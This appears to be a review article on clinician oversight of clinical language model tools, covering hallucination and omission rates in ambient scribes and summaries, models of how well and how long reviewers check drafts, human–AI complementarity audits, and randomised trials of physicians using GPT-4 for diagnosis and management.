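# Clinician Oversight and Human-Centred Design of Clinical Language Model Applications

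## What it means to keep a clinician in the loop

"Clinician in the loop" means that a computer system's output reaches the patient or the medical record only after a clinician has had the chance to change or reject it. The idea comes from engineering, and the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it for artificial intelligence in medicine (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). It has become the usual condition for letting language models draft visit notes, summarise records, answer patients' messages and suggest diagnoses. It assumes that a clinician with patients to see can also reliably find the software's errors, an assumption Toro-Tobon calls fragile.

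### Why a fluent draft can be false

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and choosing among them. Engineers first fit the model to a vast body of writing (pretraining) and then adjust it towards answers that people want (post-training). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to both stages. In pretraining, a model learns what a date of birth looks like, so it can produce one for anybody, even if the training text gave too little evidence to learn the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, their theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could teach the model to decline, but most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores higher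 on average than declining. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

In clinical drafting, most of the needed facts are already in the text given to the model, such as a transcript or a chart. This helps but doesn't guarantee accuracy. When one model was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time, although the correct answer is one. In clinical documents, a hallucination is content that the source material does not support, and an omission is clinically relevant content that is in the source but missing from the draft. A careful reader may notice a hallucination because it looks odd, but an omission isn't visible in the draft, so finding it requires remembering the visit or checking the source.

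### What the models write

An ambient scribe is software that records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note, often with a letter as well. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and other fields, points out that a transcript only has to match what people said, while a note requires judgement about what matters and what can safely be left out. The health service in England uses 27 different scribes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

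Discharge summaries and other chart summaries condense the notes, results and letters from a hospital stay for whoever treats the patient next. They are harder to check than a visit note because the person signing may not have witnessed everything they describe.

Patients and care teams write to each other through portal messages in the electronic health record. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that these messages have increased 157% over their level before the COVID-19 pandemic. Generative AI software places a draft reply beside the patient's message, and the clinician edits it or writes a new one. In a simulated oncology inbox covered by the review, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

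Diagnostic and treatment advice differs from all of these because the output is an opinion. The physician describes a case, and the model returns possible diagnoses or next steps.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a hallucination in a patient record in London. A healthy man in his twenties received an invitation to diabetic eye screening after going to hospital with severe tonsillitis. A tool named Annie had generated the summary in his general practice record. The summary gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City, and omitted the tonsillitis. It instead described type 2 diabetes and chest pain from likely angina, and listed drugs with doses.

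Omissions can be much smaller. According to The Next Web, one English scribe left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and so told a patient they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Information can also be lost through a false statement. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

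How often such errors occur depends heavily on the tool and on how errors are counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues, whose clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. If the 1.47% rate applied to each sentence independently, a 30-sentence note would have a little over a one in three chance of containing a hallucination. Other studies of medical summaries report rates as high as 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such research.

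The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that evaluators had noted incorrect, invented or incomplete content in notes from most of the commercial AI scribes that the province approved. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the tests used only two simulated conversations. The results therefore show that the errors are easy to provoke but give little indication of how often they occur in practice.

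### Where the clinician can stand

Designers have placed the clinician in at least six positions, which differ in what the clinician sees, when they see it, and what happens if they do nothing.

| Placement | What the clinician sees | When | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing every draft | A complete document to edit, sign or discard | Before filing or sending | The draft waits, unsigned |
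| Consulting advice at will | The model's answer to a question | Whenever the clinician asks | No advice arrives and care goes on as before |
| Judging first, then seeing the model | The case alone, then the model's answer | After forming a first judgement | The first judgement stands |
| Approving a model's plan | A history and a proposed plan | After the model's consultation with the patient | The plan waits, and so does the patient |
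| Answering alerts | Nothing, until the software flags a problem | During prescribing or other decisions | The clinician's own decision stands |
| Auditing a sample | A selection of past outputs | After use | The outputs have already taken effect |

Scribes and message tools mostly rely on draft review, in which the model writes a document and the clinician edits, signs or discards it. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, considered their scribe safe as long as somebody checked each note before submission. But the safe default in the table gives less protection than it appears to, because clinicians can sign a draft with the same click whether or not anyone has read it. Review can also fail after someone notices an error. In the London case, according to a health service representative, a member of staff had spotted the false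 summary but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

Some errors are easy to spot, as when a Dutch cardiology clinic found the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as "plantenzorg", which means plant care. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft, caught at the same clinic, that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only talked about their cancer history. A hurried clinician could easily miss that error because the sentence is grammatical and medically ordinary, but they remain responsible for whatever they sign.

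When clinicians choose when to consult the model, they do more of the work before it answers. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital physicians, stresses that the physician must still gather the findings and summarise the case for the model. If the physician leaves a finding out of the summary, the model will not have it either. This arrangement also does not protect the patient of a doctor who is confidently wrong, since that doctor has no reason to consult the model.

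Asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the model's answer is meant to keep that judgement independent. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI, calls this the sequential mode and contrasts it with the simultaneous mode, in which clinicians look at the case and the output together. The sequential mode adds time to every case, including the many on which clinician and model agree.

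A doctor who signs a scribe's note was in the room for the consultation, but one who approves a plan from a model that questioned the patient has only the written account. This makes it hard to notice a question the model never asked. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* presents Symptio, a platform that takes the patient's history but leaves interpretation and decisions to the physician. One component interviews the patient, a separate one converts the answers into medical language, and a physician validates the result.

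Alerts take the least clinician time. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends that when a model flags a dangerous combination, such as the heart drugs metoprolol and verapamil, it should send the warning to a pharmacist or physician and never alter the prescription. This safeguard fails when the model misses an interaction. The same review notes that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant interactions in simulated scenarios, so a clinician cannot assume that a prescription is safe because no alert appeared.

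An audit estimates how often a tool makes errors but cannot protect patients outside the sample. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Physicians rated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. An audit can miss errors when clinicians rate their own notes, as they did in the single-group scribe study, because someone who overlooked an error when signing may well overlook it again.

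### Designing for the reviewer

Human-centred design here means building the tool around the reviewer's task, time and information, rather than building a model that writes good text and leaving the checking to whoever receives it.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* gives a worked example for patients admitted with heart failure. The system's designers listed the items that matter in managing the disease and treated each as a question to answer from the record. The model extracts the relevant passages, then writes the summary from them, and key details link to the source documents. A physician who doubts a statement can open the original passage without searching the whole chart. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries frequently finished chart review tasks more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy.

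Knowing where errors fall can serve the same purpose. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 visits and found that the location of errors may vary with their type, so a designer could direct the reviewer's attention to the riskier parts. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), Ontario's auditor instead recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed an AI-generated note before it becomes final. A confirmation step makes the review harder to forget, but it doesn't give the reviewer more time or a better view of the source.

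### How researchers measure a check

Most of this research is motivated by concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. This bias is hard to observe in ordinary work because errors that every reader misses go unrecorded. Researchers therefore often use seeded errors, mistakes they deliberately put into a model's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

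The detection rate is the share of erroneous outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects. If a physician reviews 20 drafts, 4 of which contain an error, and corrects 3 of those 4, the detection rate is 75%. A physician who rejected all 20 would have a detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without a count of the correct drafts that the reviewer rejected or introduced errors into.

Many experiments also replace the patient with a vignette, a written case. Every participant then sees the same facts, and the experimenters can settle the correct answer in advance. Vignettes are less realistic than practice, though, because someone has already picked out the relevant findings and the participants have no other patients waiting.

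### A large literature with few trials

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025 in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Of these, 1,704 set exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomised trials, which assign participants by chance so that a difference in results can be attributed to the tool. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

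The number of trials is growing from a very low base. *Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) found 5 published trials and 22 under way. Trials are also scarce in research on communication with patients. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes 96 studies, of which 5 are randomised trials and 83 examine ChatGPT. Research on summaries has neglected safety in particular. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

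Much of this literature also compares models with clinicians, which does not show how well clinicians would correct a model. Chen and colleagues found 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, and the models beat the humans in 33% of them. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that compared clinicians working with a model against clinicians working alone. They found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two supplied data for the pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy, which favoured clinicians with a model by a ratio of 1.59 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 32.74). That interval is compatible with either a very large benefit or a very large loss.

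## When a human check can work in theory

Because there are so few trials, much of the argument about clinician review rests on theory. Part of it comes from older research on people who supervise machines. The rest is arithmetic based on how often the clinician and the model are wrong and how each responds to the other's mistakes.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator is then left mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at this kind of watching, and in vigilance experiments even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half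 an hour to a display where very little happened.

A clinician reading drafts has more to do than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but another of Bainbridge's difficulties does. Managers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system an impossible task. The objection applies more to diagnostic advice than to visit notes. A doctor who was in the room has information that the scribe lacks, whereas a doctor who asks a model about a rare disease may be asking because they don't know enough to judge the answer.

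People also lose skills that they don't use. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators monitoring automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later operators would not have. Similarly, a physician who had only ever edited discharge summaries, rather than written them, would have less sense of what is missing from one.

Some obvious remedies don't help much. One classic method was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The confirmation step that Ontario's auditor recommended for scribe notes has the same weakness. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to do the checking as well. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously, but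 language models often fail in ways that aren't obvious.

Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the picture of the human as the weak part, arguing that variation in how people work is an asset without which few of human factors' own solutions would function. A clinician who leaves the inbox to phone a patient because a draft seems slightly off is usefully varying the procedure, but an experiment that counts only corrected drafts would miss it.

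Workload also affects how well people check a system's output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. This suggests that the same physician could check a single draft well but check the fortieth message of a busy afternoon badly, and that experiments that give participants one quiet task will tend to overstate how well the check works. According to slides from NASA, automating more of a task brings more benefit when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. The slides propose making the machine's workings transparent to reduce those problems without losing the benefit.

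### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a target more often when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established this, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the target's prevalence from 50% to 1% and misses rose from 7% to 30%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the question in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists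 knew they were in a study in the laboratory. But in the clinic they believed they were treating real patients, so one would expect them to have tried harder there.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no measurable effect on how well people could tell a target from its surroundings, but it made them want more evidence before reporting one. Someone who expects nothing to be wrong dismisses a doubtful sign, which produces more misses and usually fewer false alarms. The shift was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Clinicians who sign drafts seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect for them. Smaller studies also reported bigger shifts,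 a possible sign of publication bias.

However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. All of these experiments used images or other visual displays. A hallucination or an omission in a clinic note is a different sort of target, so it would be unwise to apply any of these percentages to clinical text.

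If clinicians miss errors because errors are rare, one answer is to make them less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to mitigate. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could routinely insert known cases into the workload, which would at least measure how many a reader misses. A health system could do the same by planting errors in live drafts. However, Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A planted error that the clinician misses could also reach the patient unless the software intercepts it.

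### What draft review lets through

A simple sum shows how much a falling detection rate matters:

errors sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate) + errors the reviewer adds

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies to patients and 7% of them are unsafe, about the share in the simulated oncology inbox. If clinicians catch a third of the unsafe replies, the top of the range that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) quotes from an experiment with planted errors, about 47 still go out. If only 1% of a better model's replies are unsafe, but clinicians catch just 10% of those because they have grown used to finding nothing, nine go out. These figures are illustrative, because the 7% and the one third come from different experiments and the fall to 10% is an assumption.

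With the newer model, clinicians therefore catch a much smaller share of unsafe replies, but far fewer unsafe replies go out. They stop 23 unsafe replies per thousand with the older model and one per thousand with the newer. Even if they stopped none of the newer model's unsafe replies, only ten per thousand would go out. A better model results in fewer unsafe replies going out whenever its error rate before review is below the older model's error rate after review, which here is 4.7%.

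The reviewer's own mistakes matter more as the model improves. With the newer model, clinicians remove only one error, so they do net harm if they introduce errors into more than one of the 990 safe replies. With the older model, they could introduce errors into 20 safe replies and still do more good than harm.

An increase in volume can also undo the gain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to produce. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%. In the messaging example, the newer model would let through as many unsafe replies as the older one did if the clinic sent about five times as many replies.

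The error rate depends on who counts the errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in that result, but if it is roughly right, an error rate based on clinicians' own reports leaves out most of the errors they miss. Using that rate in the calculation would make review look much safer than it is.

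### The time a check takes

Review saves time only if reading, verifying and editing the draft takes less time than writing the document from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, builds a model around this condition. The model treats checking as a steady search. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find it.

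If κ is five minutes, a clinician who spends two minutes on each draft catches 33% of the errors, and one who spends half a minute catches about 10%. On these assumptions, the ninety-second difference is enough to explain the two detection rates in the messaging example without any lapse of attention.

How long a clinician should spend checking a draft depends on the stakes. In Lijo's example, an error takes up 10 minutes if the reviewer finds and repairs it, and 600 minutes if the reviewer misses it. Checking saves time overall only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 7% do, the best checking time is about ten and a half minutes, which catches 88% of errors. If 1% do, it is about 50 seconds, which catches 15%. The shorter check is a sensible response to a better model, although someone who looked only at detection rates would conclude that the reviewer had become careless.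 Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, similarly describe over-reliance as often a rational trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of checking.

A reviewer who follows Lijo's rule lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, whether the model gets 7% of them wrong or 1%. Until the model is good enough to go unchecked, improving it speeds up the review but does not reduce the share of drafts that go out with errors. The fall from 47 unsafe replies to nine was possible only because the clinicians in that example were checking too little at first. Treating an escaped error as equivalent to ten hours of trouble also understates the harm if a patient dies. If an escaped error were counted as a thousand times worse, the threshold for leaving drafts unchecked would drop to an error rate of less than one in 100,000, and hardly any model could be said to fall below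 it.

A site also needs evidence before it can safely stop the checks. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is no higher than 0.85%, it would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind in a row without finding an error.

A worker who trusts a model too much can lose time overall while seeming to save it. Lijo calculates the effect for a worker who believes the model errs a tenth as often as it does. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the consequences of the extra missed errors are counted. Lijo also tested AI reviewers checking business briefs. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Because this experiment tested software, it gives no direct evidence about clinicians.

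In the model, a design that makes errors quicker to find helps clinicians catch more of them. Suppose that links from each statement to its source, like those in the heart failure summaries, cut κ from five minutes to two. The clinician who spends two minutes per draft would then catch 63% of errors rather than 33%, and 26 unsafe replies would go out instead of 47.

### When advice makes the team better than either party

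Diagnostic advice needs a different sum, because the clinician has an answer of their own. The hope is for complementarity, which means that clinician and model err on different cases, so that each can correct the other. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure it with an audit before they adopt a tool. For each case, evaluators record the clinician's diagnosis and plan before the clinician sees the model's answer, run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and score both against a reference standard. Their worked example is hypothetical and has 1,000 cases:

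| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

Alone, the clinician is right in 90.5% of cases and the model in 92.5%. How well they do together depends on what the clinician does when they disagree. Let g be the chance that a clinician who was wrong takes the model's right advice, and b the chance that a clinician who was right takes its wrong advice. If clinicians keep any answer that the model shares, and nobody rescues the cases that both get wrong, then in percentage points:

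team accuracy = 84.5 + 8g + 6(1 − b)

With g at 0.6 and b at 0.3, the team is right in 93.5% of cases, more often than either the clinician or the model alone. With g and b both at 0.5, it is right in 91.5% of cases, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the model alone.

If g and b are equal, the clinician follows advice just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and the team's accuracy lies between 90.5% and 92.5%. Following advice more often moves the team's accuracy towards the model's but never past it. The team beats the model only if the clinician rejects more of the model's errors (6 × (1 − b)) than its right answers (8 × (1 − g)).

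Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, derive general conditions of this kind and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which a model's large advantage over people leads them to correct fewer of its errors. A more accurate model is also harder to beat. Suppose a new version of the model in the example is wrong where the clinician is right in 2% of all cases instead of 6%, with the clinician's accuracy and the shared errors unchanged. Even clinicians who never accept wrong advice could then beat it only by accepting more than 75% of its right advice. Campagner and colleagues also found that a team can outperform both the human and the model despite automation bias, if the human's and the model's errors are sufficiently unrelated.

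g and b also depend on the system a clinician is using. The 2026 paper *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* models people as accepting advice according to their self-confidence and their trust in the system. According to the paper, people trust a model more when it agrees with them, but it helps them most where they are wrong, and no single model can maximise both trust and help. If a developer trains a model to be right exactly where physicians fail, physicians may ignore its advice in those cases.

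*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI working alone, and beat it in only 30% of cases.

### Whether the errors overlap

The double-fault rate is the share of cases that both the clinician and the model get wrong, which is 1.5% in the example. The clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, of cases. The actual rate is 2.1 times that, so each is more likely than average to err on a case the other gets wrong. Even a weak correlation can produce this increase. By the formula in Guo and colleagues, the correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

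Guo and colleagues also prove that above some level of correlation, no rule for choosing between the two answers by confidence can beat the better party. Their simple formula for that level can't be used here because it is exact only when both parties perform close to chance. With the accuracies in this example it gives 8.6, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The proof does not cover discussions in which clinician and model arrive at an answer that neither had before.

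Programs written independently can fail together, although software engineers once hoped their errors would be independent. In a 1986 experiment cited by Amoei and colleagues, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program, each written independently by different people. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. Eckhardt and Lee had shown the year before that this should be expected, because some inputs are harder than others and even programs with different designs fail on the same ones. Mammography has a similar problem, since lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Language models may also share clinicians' errors because they learn largely from what people have written and may absorb the same misleading shortcuts.

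However, Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 vignettes and found that the models' errors differed more from the physicians' errors than from each other's. But the physicians and models worked separately, and a model that sees the clinician's answer first may simply repeat it.

Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to set a limit on overlap before it starts the audit, and suggest 1.2 times the rate that independent errors would give. In the example this limit is 0.86%. The 95% confidence interval around the observed rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is entirely above the limit, so the model fails. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have had to judge more cases or restrict the tool to fewer uses. Cases that could cause serious harm get a tighter limit. Even if the model passes, it must also be accurate enough, the harm from errors that only it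 makes must be manageable, and clinicians must keep their independent judgement.

This test is very hard to pass. At the example's error rates, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. By chance, both would be wrong in about seven of 1,000 cases, but the confidence interval drops below the limit only if the auditors find two or fewer. Judging 20,000 cases against a reference standard would be a very large task for most hospitals, so many would restrict a tool even though its errors were independent of the clinician's.

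Overlap also probably deserves somewhat less weight. If the errors in the example had been independent, with g still at 0.6 and b at 0.3, the team would have been right in 93.7% of cases rather than 93.5%. Changing both g and b to 0.5 lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Amoei and colleagues ask sites to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, and this second round is probably more informative about overall accuracy. The first round matters most when the shared errors are dangerous, because neither the clinician nor the model will catch them.

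The rest of the proposal is about keeping the errors apart once the tool is in use. It has six stages:

1. At procurement, the hospital makes the purchase conditional on access to logs and a signed dossier of the ways in which the model fails.
2. Before deployment, evaluators run the audit on the hospital's own cases and decide whether to go ahead.
3. The workflow has clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, in every case.
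4. Reviewers check cases with particular warning signs, such as an unsupported citation or an atypical presentation, instead of a fixed share of all cases.
5. During use, the hospital repeats the paired counts on samples from practice. The hospital should worry if the double-fault rate goes up or the model starts to catch fewer of the clinicians' mistakes.
6. Named people can pause the tool, and must order a new audit after any material change of version or any safety signal.

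When the clinician and the model disagree, an independent second clinician reviews the case. In the example, this would happen in 14% of cases, which is a lot of second opinions for a department to provide. The sixth stage will be hard to maintain if a vendor updates its model often.

This is still a proposal. Amoei and colleagues know of nobody who has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed version of a language model on a deploying hospital's own cases.

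## Trials of diagnosis and treatment decisions with a model's help

Several research groups have run a simpler comparison than the audit Amoei and colleagues propose. They give physicians written cases, let half the physicians consult a language model, and score everyone's answers, usually alongside the model's own. In the trials below, the researchers did not alter the model's output, so any errors in it arose naturally.

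### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023, 26 of them fully trained attendings and 24 of them residents still in training. Most worked in internal medicine. A randomly chosen half had access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus in addition to their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The others had only their usual resources. The researchers gave everyone an hour for up to six cases and asked them to put the quality of their answers ahead of finishing all six.

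The cases came from a set of 105, all based on real patients, that other researchers had used in the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody has released them publicly, so GPT-4 should not have been trained on them. Goh and colleagues left out cases that were very simple or extremely rare. They also replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

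For each case, the physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, and up to two for each set of findings, for the final diagnosis and for next steps. More than half of the available points were therefore for findings for and against, and only about a tenth were for the final diagnosis.

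The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. These medians are consistent with a 19-point total, on which the gap is half a point. After adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised scores by about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, interprets this result as ruling out a large benefit but not a modest one. The results favoured GPT-4 more when only the final diagnosis was counted. The odds of giving an answer that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high for physicians with GPT-4, though the interval (0.9 to 4.0) also includes no effect. Neither group was clearly faster.

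The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 with no physician involved, running each one three times. Its median score was 92%.

In UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, said the team was surprised that adding a physician to GPT-4 had reduced accuracy. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the chatbot, and one who copied out the answers GPT-4 gave on its own would have scored far above the group's 76%. Parsons's claim is a little too strong, though, because the score mostly measures how fully someone writes out their reasoning, and a model will fill every cell of a grid at length while a physician with an hour for six cases may not. The estimate for GPT-4 alone also rests on only six cases, and its 16-point lead over physicians with conventional resources has an interval from 2 to 30 points.

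Goh and colleagues suggest prompting, the wording of the request to the model, as one explanation for the large gap. Before the comparison, they had refined a prompt that gave GPT-4 the whole case along with the questions. The physicians had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot however they liked. The physicians may also have stayed too close to the first answer they thought of, known as anchoring, and so dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. Everett and colleagues later tested a different way of arranging the exchange between physician and model.

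### Decisions with no single right answer

In a second trial, the same group studied management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient once the likely problem is known. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper lung. An immediate biopsy might be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, and repeat scans for one with a short life expectancy.

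Ninety-two physicians, about three-quarters of them attendings, had an hour to work on up to five such cases, again with or without GPT-4. A panel of five experts listed the acceptable answers for each case and agreed on the points for each answer. The lists were long, so a score of 40% does not mean that a physician passed or failed.

In this trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, the model did help. The preprint reports that physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, close to the physicians using it, but the confidence interval for that comparison is wide, ranging from the physicians scoring nine points lower than the model to seven points higher.

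Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting it made physicians pause and think harder about the patient's circumstances. If so, some of the benefit came from the extra time, and the trial cannot separate that from the benefit of GPT-4's advice. The scoring may also have favoured the GPT-4 group, because graders gave credit for every acceptable answer and took nothing off for bad ones. A physician who pasted in a long list of suggestions could only gain, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4 group may have scored better simply by writing more.

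The largest gain in the management trial, 12.1 points, was on the questions that asked for a diagnostic decision, which is evidence against concluding that language models help with treatment decisions but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of these trials, says that the contrast between their results could come from the task, the information supplied, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. It could also come partly from chance. If the points on the two scales are treated as comparable, the trials' estimates differ by 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to 12, so the effect of GPT-4 could have been the same in both.

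### How much training explains

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that found a larger gain. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 of the 60 licensed physicians completed it. They had 75 minutes for up to six diagnostic cases, and the graders used a rubric much like the one in the US diagnosis trial. The assisted group used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The control group could use resources such as PubMed (the index of medical research) and Google without its AI summaries, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*.

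Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

| Trial | Usual resources | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, US, GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, US, GPT-4 (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
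| Diagnosis, Pakistan, GPT-4o (means) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |

On the adjusted figures, physicians using the model closed about an eighth of the gap between unassisted physicians and the model alone in the US diagnosis trial, about 70% in the Pakistan trial and nearly 90% in the management trial. These shares are rough because the size of the gap is uncertain in all three trials.

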